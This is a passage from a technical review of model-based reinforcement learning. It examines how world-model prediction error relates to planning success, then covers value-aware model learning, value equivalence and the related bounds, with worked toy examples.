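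Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, avoided this problem by measuring LeWorldModel's errors in physical terms. They trained a separate network to estimate object positions from the latent states of real images, froze it, and applied it to the predicted latent states. They then trained the released models for five more epochs (passes through the training data), with three runs per task. After each epoch, they tested the planner on PushT, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position.

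The first epoch reduced the one-step error by 32% and raised the success rate from 90% to 94.4%. The next four epochs reduced the error by a further 11% but raised the success rate by only 0.2 percentage points. Across the 15 checkpoints from the first epoch onwards, the correlation between error and success rate was −0.01.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the effect may have been too small to detect. If success had kept rising with accuracy at the same rate as in the first epoch, the remaining reduction in error would have added only about one point of success. Cheung and He estimate that they can't detect differences smaller than 4 to 7 points with 50 test trajectories. Their result on TwoRoom, a task of moving through a doorway, is more convincing: the error fell by 93%, while success changed by −0.7 points, with a confidence interval from −4.2 to +3.1. They also found that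 the measured success of an unchanged model could vary by up to 26 points between evaluation seeds, so comparisons based on a single run may be mostly noise.

Distance to the goal may explain some of the disagreement between studies. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), which also tests LeWorldModel on TwoRoom, compares three checkpoints whose one-step errors differ by up to a factor of seven. Lower error was associated with better planning when the goal was near, but when it was farther away, the two most accurate checkpoints did worse than random actions. But the checkpoints also differed in how much context they received, and three are too few to separate the effect of context from that of prediction error.

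A planner can also fail to reach distant targets without any model error. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, tested simulated robot-arm tasks with a planner that looks five steps ahead and picks the actions predicted to end closest to the target. When they replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, which predicts perfectly, the planner succeeded 92% of the time with the target five steps away, but only 41% of the time with it twenty steps away. With the learned model, it succeeded 40% of the time at twenty steps, so better predictions could hardly have improved the result.

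The planner's score caused the problem. A robot may have to move its gripper away from the target before it can grasp an object, but a five-step plan that begins this detour scores worse than one that heads straight for the target. Alrasheed and colleagues found that using a predictor 81 times larger improved predictions but did not help the planner reach more distant targets, whereas planning more steps ahead did. A weak relationship between model error and success may therefore mean that something else is limiting the agent. Errors that are harmless with a short-sighted planner could matter with a better one.

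### Errors that all the options share

As with model C, an error that affects all the options may leave the choice between them unchanged. Min and colleagues used this to split the prediction error in two. They restored a simulator to the same state again and again, ran a different candidate action sequence each time, and compared the results with the model's predictions. Let p<sub>j</sub> be the predicted latent state at the end of candidate j, z<sub>j</sub> the latent state that the model's encoder computes from the real outcome, and p̄ and z̄ their averages over all K candidates. If δ<sub>j</sub> = p<sub>j</sub> − z<sub>j</sub> is the error on candidate j and δ̄ = p̄ − z̄ is the average error, then

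$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\|\delta_j\|^2=\|\bar\delta\|^2+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\|\delta_j-\bar\delta\|^2$$

The first term on the right is the shared error, which shifts every prediction by the same amount. The second is the difference error, which measures how badly the model predicts the differences between candidates.

Suppose latent states are single numbers, the goal is 10, and two candidates lead to 3 and 5, so the second is better. A model that predicts 6 and 8 has only shared error, and it ranks the candidates correctly despite a mean squared error of 9. A model that predicts 4.5 and 3.5 has only difference error, and it ranks the wrong candidate first even though its mean squared error is 2.25.

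Shared error isn't always harmless, though. If the goal were 6.5 instead of 10, the first model would wrongly prefer the candidate it expects to end at 6. Unlike a shared error in *value*, a shared error in the predicted *state* may not cancel, because the planner still has to convert states into distances from the goal. With squared distances, the shared error changes the gap between candidates i and j by

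$$2\,\langle \bar p-\bar z,\;p_i-p_j\rangle$$

This is zero if the shared error is at right angles to the difference between the two predictions, and it can be large if the error and the difference point the same way.

Min and colleagues measured both parts in four other latent models, including DreamerV3 and DINO-WM. They tested each model on PushT, TwoRoom, Reacher (where a jointed arm moves to a target pose) and Cube (where a robot arm moves a block). They used 256 starting states per task and 300 candidates from each state. The shared error was the larger part in 14 of the 16 model-task combinations.

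They then corrected one part at a time, using the real outcomes, and checked how well each corrected model ranked the candidates by their physical distance from the goal. In six of those 14 combinations, correcting the difference error gave a better ranking and a better top 30 than correcting the shared error, although it left more prediction error. In an earlier sample of 64 starts, removing the shared error from DINO-WM on Reacher eliminated 92% of the total error but barely changed the rank correlation with physical distance, from 0.633 to 0.635. Removing the difference error, which made up the other 8%, raised the correlation to 0.836.

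Correcting the shared error supplies one true average for each starting state, but correcting the differences supplies 300 true contrasts, so the comparison favours the difference correction in this respect. The experiment therefore doesn't show which part is more worth reducing by training. The size of each part also depends on the candidates. When Min and colleagues used only four candidates per start, chosen differently, the difference error was the larger part in 15 of 16 combinations. They also couldn't explain the six reversals by the angle between the shared error and the candidate differences, because the angle was about the same in the other ten combinations.

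On Cube, neither correction could help much because the problem was the planner's score, as in Alrasheed and colleagues' experiment. Even when the planner scored the real outcomes, its ranking was almost uncorrelated with the block's physical distance from the goal.

In a separate study with LeWorldModel, Min and colleagues picked the 30 best-looking candidates for each of 64 starts per task, averaged their actions and carried out the result in the simulator. On PushT and Reacher, correcting the shared error now worked better than correcting the differences. The two studies used different models, candidates and ways of scoring the result, and Min and colleagues couldn't determine which of these caused the reversal. There seems to be no general rule about which part of the error to fix.

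They also tried to train better models by fine-tuning LeWorldModel with six training losses on four tasks, three times each, for a total of 72 runs. Some losses made the predicted differences more accurate, but none of those they tested with a full planner produced a confirmed gain in success over ordinary squared error. On Reacher, one loss reduced the difference error by 8.4% and changed success by −2.3 points, with an interval from −8.1 to +3.5, so a large gain is unlikely but a small one is possible.

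The runs did reveal a way for squared error to mislead. If a model can't predict which way an action will move the block, it can lower its expected error by predicting almost no movement. After further training on PushT with squared error, the model's predicted differences between the outcomes of actions, measured twenty model steps ahead, shrank from 71% to 25% of their true size. The model's difference error fell, but the planner's success rate also fell, from 89% to 82%. The study doesn't establish that the shrinking caused the drop in success.

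### Simulated people as training partners

In these experiments a planner used the model while acting. An agent can also train inside a model, as in Dyna, and an unrealistic model may then even help. Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, studied simulated humans that serve as practice partners for robots. They built eight models of motorway drivers and six of a person handing over an object, mostly by fitting them to recordings of real people. They trained a robot policy with each model, then tested each policy with separately fitted versions of all the models for that task.

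None of the standard measures of realism tested could reliably identify the best partner. One popular measure, the Fréchet distance, compresses simulated and real behaviour into a few numbers and then compares their statistics. In the handover task, the worst partner scored best under all fourteen compression settings tested. In the driving task, the top-scoring partner ranged from the best to nearly the worst, depending on the settings.

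Training a policy with the same driver model used in the test was not always best either. When the other cars in the test followed one standard rule-based model, policies trained with five other models did better than the one trained with it. Three of those five were neural networks that crashed in 45% to 63% of runs. Jiang and colleagues suggest that training with difficult drivers helps a policy cope with more situations, up to a point. Drivers that moved at random crashed in over 90% of runs and were poor training partners.

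The study's overall score may exaggerate the benefit of erratic partners because it averages over all the test models, including the random drivers. The experiments involved no real people, and they used so few models that a measure could do well or badly by luck.

### From small settings to large models

Small experiments are good at isolating causes. In the gridworld, the experimenters know which numbers matter, can calculate the true values, and can move error around while holding everything else fixed. A single pair of models is then enough to refute the claim that lower total error always means better decisions. But artificial noise can't show where a large video model's errors naturally fall, or how much they harm the decisions of a planner that reads every part of the prediction. The seven learned networks give reason for caution, because the neat relationship disappeared once the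 errors came from training rather than from the experimenters.

Evidence from large models is mostly correlational. *World-in-World* found that controllability matters more than visual quality when agents use video generators with up to 14 billion parameters to imagine views of a scene and identify a partly hidden object. The benchmark measures controllability by comparing the predicted images with what the agent saw after taking the same actions, so controllability is itself a measure of predictive accuracy. The result counts against judging models by visual quality and gives some support to judging them by predictive accuracy.

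*WorldArena* (2026) likewise found that the commercial video models Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 had the best visual scores but did not do as well on measures designed for robotics. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) studied a different use of world models, testing robot policies inside them, and found the opposite. Image quality and even aesthetic quality correlated strongly with a model's usefulness, while a measure of interaction quality was much less reliable. One possible reason is that stronger models tend to be better at everything, so almost any quality score will correlate with usefulness when the models differ widely in ability. The correlation could disappear among models of similar strength.

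Success in a simulator may not carry over to a real robot either. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) found only a weak association between success in simulation and success on physical tasks, and several models that worked in simulation had almost no success on the physical tasks. Yu and colleagues add that many papers report only reconstruction error and final success, so readers can't separate the model's contribution from the planner's.

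The missed key pickup in the gridworld has a parallel at larger scale. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks and found that its errors were concentrated in situations that were rare in the training data. Cheung and He connect this pattern to decisions. On PushT, the original model succeeded in every trial that started with the block in a well-covered area but in only 80% of those that started in a sparsely covered one. Raising the share of sparsely covered positions in the training sample from 27% to 44% did not clearly help, as success from those positions rose by 1.2 points, with an interval from −3.6 to +6.0.

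## Training a model on its value errors

Prediction error is a poor guide to how well an agent will plan with a model, so researchers have tried to train models on something closer to their use. Joseph and colleagues had to plan with every candidate model to do this. In 2017, Farahmand and colleagues introduced value-aware model learning (VAML), which uses a loss that avoids planning with each candidate.

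### Deriving the loss

If the rewards are known, value iteration depends on the model only through the expected value of the next state, so the natural thing to penalise is the error in that expected value. Squared and averaged over the data, it gives the loss

$$\ell(\hat P;V)=\sum_{s,a}\nu(s,a)\Big(\sum_{s'}\big[P(s'\mid s,a)-\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\big]V(s')\Big)^2$$

where ν(s,a) is the share of the data in which the agent took action a in state s.

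This loss ranks the three models of the choice between L and R very differently from likelihood. If both actions are equally common in the data, model A has value errors of 0 and 0, model B has −0.8 and +0.6, and model C has −3 and −3. Their losses are therefore 0, 0.5 and 9. Model A has the lowest possible loss, even though it had by far the worst likelihood.

The difficulty is that the loss contains V. The agent needs a model to work out the values, and here it needs the values to train the model. Farahmand and colleagues' solution was to assume only that V belongs to some class of functions F, such as all the value functions the planner can represent, and to prepare for the worst one:

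$$\ell_F(\hat P)=\sum_{s,a}\nu(s,a)\,\sup_{V\in F}\Big(\sum_{s'}\big[P(s'\mid s,a)-\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\big]V(s')\Big)^2$$

A model with a low worst-case loss gives nearly correct updates, on average over the data, for any value function V in the class. The loss is stricter than necessary because it is maximized over V separately for each state and action, while a planner uses the same V everywhere.

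Training now has to solve a min-max problem. It looks for the model with the smallest loss, but computing a model's loss means searching F for the value functions that maximize its error. Those functions can change whenever the model changes. If F is a set of neural networks, the inner search may get stuck at a function that doesn't maximize the error, and it then underestimates the model's loss.

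The inner search is easy if the value functions are linear. Suppose that V(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) is a list of features of the state and w is a list of weights with length at most B. The worst weights point in the direction of the model's error in the average features, so

$$\sup_{\|w\|\le B}\Big|\sum_{s'}[P-\hat P]\,w\cdot\phi(s')\Big|=B\,\Big\|\sum_{s'}[P-\hat P]\,\phi(s')\Big\|$$

The model then only has to predict the average of each feature. If the vacuum's planner used twenty features of its camera image, the model would have to predict twenty averages, however many pixels the image had. Farahmand and colleagues derived the gradient of the loss for linear value functions and models from the exponential family, a broad set of probability distributions that includes the bell curve. Farahmand later acknowledged that the optimisation can be difficult outside such cases.

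### Why likelihood is a loose target

Maximum likelihood also controls the value error, but indirectly. The argument has two steps. The first bounds the value error by the total error in the probabilities, multiplied by the largest value that any state can have:

$$\Big|\sum_{s'}[P-\hat P]V(s')\Big|\le\sum_{s'}|P-\hat P|\cdot\max_{s'}|V(s')|$$

The second step is Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the total error in the probabilities by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

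$$\sum_{s'}|P-\hat P|\le\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\hat P)},\qquad \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\hat P)=\sum_{s'}P(s')\log\frac{P(s')}{\hat P(s')}$$

The divergence measures how far the model's average log-probability for real transitions falls short of the best achievable, and maximum likelihood minimises an estimate of it. If the divergence is close to zero, so is the value error, so a model that fits well enough will produce good updates.

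It isn't necessary, though, because each step can lose a lot. These are the figures for action L, where the largest value is 10:

| Model | Actual value error | Bound from total probability error | Bound from KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 9.0 | 13.0 |
| B | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| C | 3.0 | 6.0 | 6.8 |

Model A has the largest bounds even though its net error is zero. The first step loosens the bounds most for this model, because taking absolute values stops the errors on x and y from cancelling.

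In the extreme case where every state has the same value, the value error is zero for every model, including one that picks next states at random, because the differences between P and P̂ sum to zero. Learning P accurately by maximum likelihood would still take a great deal of data and capacity. *Model-Advantage and Value-Aware Models for Model-Based* (2021) similarly compares bounds on the performance of policies, and again maximising likelihood minimises the looser bound.

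The looseness matters most when the model class is too small to contain the true environment, because the divergence then has a positive lower bound. Maximizing likelihood in that case guarantees little about value error, and another model in the same class may have a much lower value error.

### How many value functions to prepare for

The worst-case loss depends heavily on the class F. *Equivalence Between Wasserstein and Value-Aware Loss for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Cater and colleagues, 2018) shows that when F consists of all *1-Lipschitz* functions, those whose values in two states differ by no more than the distance between the states, the square root of the worst-case loss for a state and action is exactly the Wasserstein distance between the true and predicted distributions of the next state. If moving probability p over a distance d counts as p × d, the Wasserstein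 distance is the smallest total needed to turn one distribution into the other.

Moving probability p over a distance d changes the expected value of a 1-Lipschitz function by at most p × d, so the value error can't exceed the Wasserstein distance. Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality shows that some 1-Lipschitz function reaches this limit, so the worst-case error equals the Wasserstein distance. If values can change by up to C per unit of distance, the worst-case error is C times the Wasserstein distance.

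The Wasserstein distance depends on where the states are and not on the reward. Suppose x, y and z lie along a corridor in that order, with y and z ten metres apart. The table gives the worst-case losses of the three models for several choices of F:

| Value functions in the class | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the true one | 0 | 0.50 | 9.00 |
| All with values from 0 to 10 that are equal in x and y | 0 | 0.50 | 9.00 |
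| All 1-Lipschitz functions, with x and y 1 metre apart | 0.16 | 0.56 | 10.08 |
| All 1-Lipschitz functions, with x and y 10 metres apart | 16.25 | 1.25 | 22.63 |
| All with values from 0 to 10 | 16.25 | 0.50 | 9.00 |

Model A's confusion of x and y is harmless in every row because both states have a true value of 10. But the loss can reflect this only if the class excludes value functions that treat x and y very differently. In the last row, the class only limits how extreme the values can be, so the loss depends only on how much probability the model misplaces. The models then rank B, C, A, as they do under maximum likelihood.

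So with a broad enough class of value functions, the value-aware loss becomes a general measure of accuracy again. Asadi and colleagues count this equivalence in favour of the Wasserstein distance, since a model trained to minimise it is automatically value-aware. But this training takes into account only how smoothly values change, so it would produce the same model for every task with equally smooth values. The Wasserstein distance has one practical advantage over likelihood, because it treats a prediction close to the true outcome as a small error. When a narrower class is enough, the distance is only an upper bound on the worst-case loss, as Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*.

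True values aren't always smooth either. Asadi and colleagues prove that value iteration produces a Lipschitz value function if γK < 1, where K is the largest factor by which one step can increase the distance between two starting states (measured by the Wasserstein distance between their next states). The limit on how fast values can change is then

$$C=\frac{K_R}{1-\gamma K}$$

where K<sub>R</sub> is how fast the reward changes with the state. With γ = 0.9 and K<sub>R</sub> = 1, the limit is 10 if K = 1 and 100 if K = 1.1. At K = 1.2 the theorem no longer applies. A pole balanced on a cart is a natural case where small differences grow, because two slightly different tilts soon become very different ones. Asadi and colleagues suspect that values are Lipschitz under more general conditions, but they leave this open.

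If F is too narrow, the loss can miss errors that matter. For example, if every function in F gives x and y the same value but y is actually worth nothing, model A still has zero loss even though it overestimates the probability of y by 0.45. The designer has to know enough about the task to leave out irrelevant value functions without leaving out the true one.

### Fitting the model to the current values

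Farahmand avoided this choice in 2018 with Iterative VAML. The method uses the fact that value iteration doesn't need a model that is right for every possible V. At each step it only needs the expected value of the next state under its current estimate, which is a known function. The algorithm starts from an initial estimate and repeats four steps:

1. Collect transitions from the real environment and add them to the earlier data.
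2. Fit the model so that its expected next value matches the current estimate V̂<sub>k</sub> at the states that actually followed. This means minimising

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\hat V_k(s'_i)-\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s_i,a_i)\,\hat V_k(s')\Big)^2$$

3. Use the new model for one step of value iteration. In a large state space, the agent fits a function to the updated action values instead of storing them in a table.
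4. Take the highest action value in each state as the new estimate V̂<sub>k+1</sub>.

After K rounds, the agent acts on the final action values. If the rewards are unknown, it learns them by ordinary regression.

The robot vacuum shows why the model has to change from round to round. Suppose the first value estimate is the best immediate reward in each state, which is 1 for a high or low battery and −4 for a flat one. High and low then have the same value, so a model in which cleaning on a high battery always leaves it low has no loss, although the real chance is one half. The first step of value iteration changes the estimates to 1.9 for high, 0.9 for low and −3.1 for flat. The same prediction then gives an expected next value of 0.9 instead of 1.4, so the second round has to correct it.

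Each round now requires only a regression, with no inner search. However, the agent must fit K models, one for each value estimate. The sum over next states can also take a lot of computation, so Farahmand suggests replacing it with the average over a few next states drawn from the model. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) reports that such sampled losses don't always identify the correct model.

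The agent could fit the action values directly to the recorded next states and their current values, without a model. A model can help by supplying extra experience, as in Dyna. Farahmand points out that an agent that also learns which states and actions tend to occur can generate any number of imagined transitions. A model class may also contain useful knowledge, such as the equations of motion of a cart. But if it contains no more knowledge than the value function, the case for learning a model seems much weaker.

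### How errors build up over the rounds

For a single round, Farahmand proves that the squared value error of the fitted model is at most that of the best model in the class for the current value estimate, plus a term that vanishes with unlimited data. With enough data, the method therefore does about as well as its model class allows. Maximum likelihood has no such guarantee, because the model with the highest likelihood may not have the lowest value error.

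The second term comes from having limited data. With n transitions it shrinks in proportion to

$$n^{-1/(1+\alpha)}$$

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how rich the model class is. For a very simple class, doubling the data roughly halves this term. For the richest classes that the theorem covers, halving it takes about four times as much data. The proof assumes a convex model class, in which any mixture of two models is also a model, and neural networks generally don't satisfy this.

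A small model class can also meet the requirements of Iterative VAML more easily than those of VAML. VAML needs one model that works for all the value functions in F, while Iterative VAML can use a different model for each value estimate as it comes up.

A second theorem covers all K rounds. It bounds the regret of the final policy, averaged over whichever situations the designer cares about:

$$\text{average regret}\;\le\;\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big[\bar C\,\max_{k<K}\big(\|d_k\|+\gamma\|e_k\|\big)+2\gamma^{K}R_{\max}\Big]$$

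- **e<sub>k</sub>** is the model's error in the expected next value in round k. The bars mean the root mean square over the data. Iterative VAML trains the model to reduce exactly this quantity.
- **d<sub>k</sub>** is the error from fitting a function to the updated action values, which would exist even with a perfect model.
- **2γ<sup>K</sup>R<sub>max</sub>** is the cost of stopping after K rounds, where R<sub>max</sub> is the largest possible reward. With γ = 0.9 and rewards up to 1, it adds less than 0.01 to the bound after 100 rounds.
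- **2γ/(1−γ)²** allows for errors that build up over time. It is 180 for γ = 0.9 and 19,800 for γ = 0.99.
- **C̄** is the *concentrability coefficient*, which measures how well the data cover the situations that the agent could reach.

C̄ is based on the ratio of how often the agent could be in each situation k steps from now to how often that situation occurs in the data. For each k, this ratio is averaged over the data as a root mean square, using the sequence of policies that makes the average largest. C̄ combines these averages for all k, and with γ = 0.9 it gives the most weight to situations nine or ten steps ahead.

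Suppose some sequence of policies is certain to take the agent to situations that make up 1% of the data after k steps. The ratio is 100 in those situations and 0 elsewhere, so its root mean square is 10. If those situations make up only one transition in 10,000, the root mean square is 100. If they never occur in the data, C̄ is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

The factor is needed because the loss is an average over the data, so it can be small even when the model makes a large error about a rare event, like the missed key pickup in the gridworld. Training on value errors changes how much each recorded transition matters, but it adds no information about transitions missing from the data. C̄ is pessimistic because it allows for policies that the agent would never follow, but we can't identify those policies with certainty while the agent is still learning.

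Even with perfect coverage (C̄ = 1), the bound can exceed the value of any possible policy. With γ = 0.9, a model error of 0.1 in every round and no other errors, the bound is 16.2, but no policy can be worth more than 10 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing which errors matter than for certifying a particular agent. It also holds however the models were trained, including by maximum likelihood, so it doesn't show that Iterative VAML leads to better policies. The argument for Iterative VAML is that it reduces e<sub>k</sub> directly.

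The early experimental evidence is thin. In their 2017 paper, Farahmand and colleagues compared VAML with maximum likelihood on one simple problem, and Asadi and colleagues describe the result as an improvement. Farahmand's 2018 paper is theoretical and leaves experiments to future work. Later attempts to use these losses with neural networks often gave disappointing results, and *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based* (2022) tries to explain why.

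### Accurate values and correct choices

Farahmand calls Iterative VAML "decision-aware" because it takes the decision problem into account. But its loss measures errors in value, so value-aware training would select model B over model C, although only B makes the agent choose the wrong action.

A low enough loss guarantees the right choice. If two actions are equally common in the data, a model with loss ℓ can overrate one relative to the other by at most 2√ℓ. The action gap between L and R is 1, so any model with a loss below 0.25 leads to the right choice. Above 0.25, the loss alone doesn't determine whether the choice is right. Likelihood and value are related similarly, in that a good enough score is sufficient but not necessary.

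One could instead penalise the error in the *difference* between the two action values. The loss would then be zero for models A and C and 1.96 for B. But it would also be 1.96 for a model that overrated L by 0.8 and underrated R by 0.6, although those errors favour the action that is already best. The difference loss would also ignore C's shared error, which the value-aware loss rightly penalises because it can harm an earlier decision.

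Training on the reward lost would avoid both problems in principle, but it provides almost no gradient for training. Suppose a small adjustment to model B moves 0.01 of L's probability from z back to x. The model's value for L rises from 8.2 to 8.3, but its value for R is 8.6, so the agent still chooses R and loses exactly 1. The value-aware loss, however, falls from 0.50 to about 0.43. More adjustments in the same direction would eventually raise L's value above R's, but the reward would not change until then.

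## Value equivalence, and how the harmless errors run out as tasks are added

Model A's confusion of states x and y is harmless in the choice between L and R because both states are worth 10. In a second task in the same environment, x is still worth 10 but y and z are worth nothing. The true values are then 5 for L and 4 for R, but under model A they are 0.5 and 7.5, so the agent chooses R. The same error now leads to the wrong choice, so whether a model is good enough depends on which tasks the agent will face.

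### Interchangeable models

Grimm and colleagues built a theory around this dependence. Take a set of policies Π and a set of functions 𝒱 that assign a number to each state. Two models are *value equivalent* for these sets if they give the same Bellman update for every policy in Π and every function in 𝒱. A learned model is value equivalent to the environment if

$$\hat T^{\pi}V=T^{\pi}V\quad\text{for every }\pi\in\Pi\text{ and every }V\in\mathcal V$$

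where T̂ is the Bellman operator computed with the model. The functions may be true value functions or the rough estimates that come up during planning. A planner that uses only these policies and functions gets the same numbers from either model, so a designer can pick whichever model is easier to learn or store.

Adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of equivalent models. If the model class contains the true model, that model always stays in the set, and it is the only one left once every possible policy and function is included. If the class doesn't contain the true model, no equivalent model is left at that point.

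The set shrinks only when the new functions are independent of the old ones. If a model gives the right expected next value for two functions, it also gives the right one for any weighted sum of them. Similarly, one policy per action is enough to cover all policies, because every policy is a mixture of actions. With m independent policies and k independent functions, Grimm and colleagues prove that the equivalent transition tables have at most

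$$|S|\,\big(|S||A|-mk\big)$$

dimensions, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. An environment with 10 states and 4 actions has 40 lists of ten probabilities. Each list sums to 1, so 360 numbers are free before the model has to match anything. With four policies, one per action, five functions reduce the bound to 200 and ten functions reduce it to 0. Each function removes 40 dimensions, one for every combination of state and action.

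The bound is slightly loose because it doesn't account for probabilities summing to 1. Five functions leave 200 free numbers only if some weighted sum of the functions is the same in every state. Otherwise they leave at most 160, and nine functions with no such weighted sum are enough to identify the true model.

The choice between L and R is a small example of this. Each action has three probabilities that sum to one, so two numbers are free. The first task fixes one of them, and model A is wrong only about the other. The second task fixes that one too, so only the true model is value equivalent for both tasks.

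The number of tasks is a poor measure of how much a model has to get right. For a fixed policy, values are linear in the rewards, so a thousand tasks whose rewards are mixtures of the same five rewards give that policy at most five linearly independent value functions. But a new mixture may have a different best policy, which can add value functions that the model has never had to match.

### How maximum likelihood can miss an equivalent model

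Grimm and colleagues also prove that maximum likelihood can pick a model that isn't value equivalent even when the model class contains one that is. Their example has three states, and the agent receives a reward of 1 whenever it arrives in state 1. From states 2 and 3 it always moves to state 1, and in state 1 it chooses between actions a and b. The better action is the one more likely to keep it in state 1. The only restriction on the model class is that a model must give states 1 and 3 the same probability after either action.

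| | Action a: chances of states 1, 2, 3 | Action b: chances of states 1, 2, 3 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | a |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | b |
| Fitted for value equivalence | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | a |

Maximum likelihood gets the probability of state 2 exactly right and has to split the rest equally. But states 2 and 3 always have the same value, so only the probability of state 1 matters. The value-equivalence loss brings that probability as close to the truth as the model class allows. With γ = 0.9, choosing b instead of a lowers the value of state 1 from 7.1 to 6.1.

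The better model predicts transitions very poorly. It assigns zero probability to state 2, even though action a leads there 40% of the time, so its likelihood drops to zero the first time that transition appears in the data.

No model in this class is exactly equivalent to the environment, because none can give state 1 a probability above 0.5. If the true probabilities for action a were 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the last model in the table would be exactly equivalent. But maximum likelihood would still give 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the agent would still pick b.

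To see whether this matters in larger problems, Grimm and colleagues limited the capacity of their models in two small games. In one, the agent moves through a grid of four rooms, and in the other it slides a paddle to catch a falling ball. They required the transition table to have low rank, so the model first assigns each state to a few intermediate groups, with some probability for each, and then predicts the next state from the group alone. They fitted models to data from random actions, planned with them, and measured how well the resulting policies performed in the real game.

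The value-equivalent models led to better policies than models trained by maximum likelihood in every reported setting for these games, and the advantage was greatest under the tightest limits. They had a similar advantage on the cart-and-pole task, where neural networks represented both the model and the values.

In some of these experiments, the functions the models had to match were true value functions of random policies, which an agent in an unknown environment wouldn't have. This extra information could have helped the value-equivalent models, but it can't be the whole explanation, because they kept their advantage when the functions came from the class the agent used to represent its own value estimates. The problems are small, with at most 250 states in the two games.

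### Matching only the true values

Value equivalence tests every policy against every function in the set. But to evaluate a policy correctly, a model only needs to reproduce that policy's own value function. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) therefore defines a looser relation, in which a model is *proper value equivalent* for a set of policies if each policy has the same value function in the model as in the environment. Individual predictions can be wrong as long as the errors' effects on these values cancel.

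If a model gives the correct value for every deterministic policy, then any policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the environment. A policy that is optimal in the model has at least as high a value in the model as the environment's optimal policy does. Since the model has both values right, the same is true in the environment. The agent can therefore plan optimally with any of the equivalent models.

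The set of policies has to include the truly best one, or the model may undervalue that policy and lead the agent to choose another. The agent doesn't know in advance which policy is best, so without further information the set has to include all deterministic policies. An environment with 10 states and 4 actions has more than a million of them. In practice an agent can enforce the condition for only a few policies, such as its current one in MuZero, and the guarantee then no longer applies.

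Proper value equivalence can allow a model to make many errors. For example, its predictions about the carpet pattern in the vacuum's camera image can be completely wrong. Ordinary value equivalence would eventually require those predictions to be right, because with enough functions, some would depend on the carpet. Grimm and colleagues trained a model of the four-rooms grid using proper value equivalence. Its simulated paths included many diagonal moves, which the real grid doesn't allow, but their effects on the values balanced out.

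Requiring proper value equivalence for all policies can also rule out every error in the model's transition probabilities. Without the camera, the vacuum has four deterministic policies, since it can either clean or dock at each of two battery levels, high and low. If the rewards are known, only the true transition probabilities give all four policies the right values. But the vacuum can act well with a less accurate model, because its best choice on a low battery can stay the same even when the model is far off about the chance of running flat. The requirement is stricter than planning needs because the model must also get the values of bad policies exactly right.

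A looser condition is easier for a small model to meet. In the four-rooms grid, Grimm and colleagues compared models trained to match the values of deterministic policies with models trained to match the values of all policies, including ones that choose actions at random. As they lowered the rank of the models, training on deterministic policies alone led to better plans.

### Settling for an approximate match

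A limited model will seldom match even the functions that matter exactly, and the agent has only estimates of those functions anyway. In 2022, Grimm, Barreto and Singh, in *Approximate Value Equivalence*, extended the theory to cover both problems. Suppose the model's updates, looking j steps ahead, are within ε of the true ones for every policy, and the value functions used in training are within η of the true ones. Then the policy that is optimal in the model has a regret of at most

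$$\frac{2\,(\varepsilon+2\gamma^{j}\eta)}{1-\gamma^{j}}$$

With γ = 0.9 and both errors at 0.1, the bound is 5.6 for one-step updates and 0.52 for ten-step updates. The bound is smaller for longer updates because they depend less on the estimated values at the end. But longer updates are harder to model accurately. A model whose one-step updates are off by 0.1 can have ten-step updates that are off by 0.65.

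If the training functions aren't close to true value functions, a more general version of the bound applies, with two terms. The first is the model's error in fitting the training functions. The second measures how far those functions, and certain weighted sums of them, are from the true value functions. Adding functions reduces the second term but, when the model's capacity is limited, tends to increase the first because the model has more to fit.

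Grimm and colleagues looked for this trade-off in the four-rooms grid. They generated between 1 and 19 functions, each assigning a random number to every state, and fitted models of different ranks to them. Some low-rank models led to better plans when they had fewer functions to match. So a small model can gain from matching a few functions closely rather than many roughly. Because the functions had nothing to do with the task, the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often it would with the functions a real planner uses.

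In *Deciding What to Model*, Arumugam and Van Roy (2022) approach the same trade-off by asking how much information an agent should try to acquire about its environment. Their example is an agent acting in N environments at once, where the first gives a reward of up to 1 per step, the second up to 1/2, the third up to 1/3, and so on. A standard Bayesian agent would try to learn all of them in full detail, but an agent with limited time or memory would do better to concentrate on the first few.

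Their algorithm makes this choice automatically. Before each episode it samples a possible environment from the agent's current beliefs and simplifies it, and the agent then acts optimally for the simplified version. The method of simplification comes from rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of lossy compression. It keeps as little information about the true environment as it can while holding the expected distortion below a threshold D. The distortion is the square of the largest error in any Bellman update, for a chosen set of policies and functions. Over K episodes of H steps each, the expected regret is at most

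$$\sqrt{\bar\Gamma\,K\,\mathcal R(D)}+2KH\sqrt{D}$$

Here ℛ(D) is the amount of information the agent has to learn, and Γ̄ is an upper bound on the squared regret the agent incurs per unit of information gained.

The first term is the loss from learning, and its average per episode falls as the agent gains experience. The second is the loss from the simplification, which stays the same in every episode. With H = 10 and D = 0.0001, this second term allows a loss of 0.2 per episode. A coarse model may therefore be better than a detailed one if the agent will run for only a few episodes, but worse if it will run for years.

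Adding policies or functions to the set can raise ℛ(D) but never lower it, so supporting more uses never takes less information. Requiring less information can speed up learning. When Arumugam and Van Roy measured distortion by the optimal action values alone, their regret bound for finite environments grew with the square root of the number of states rather than linearly.

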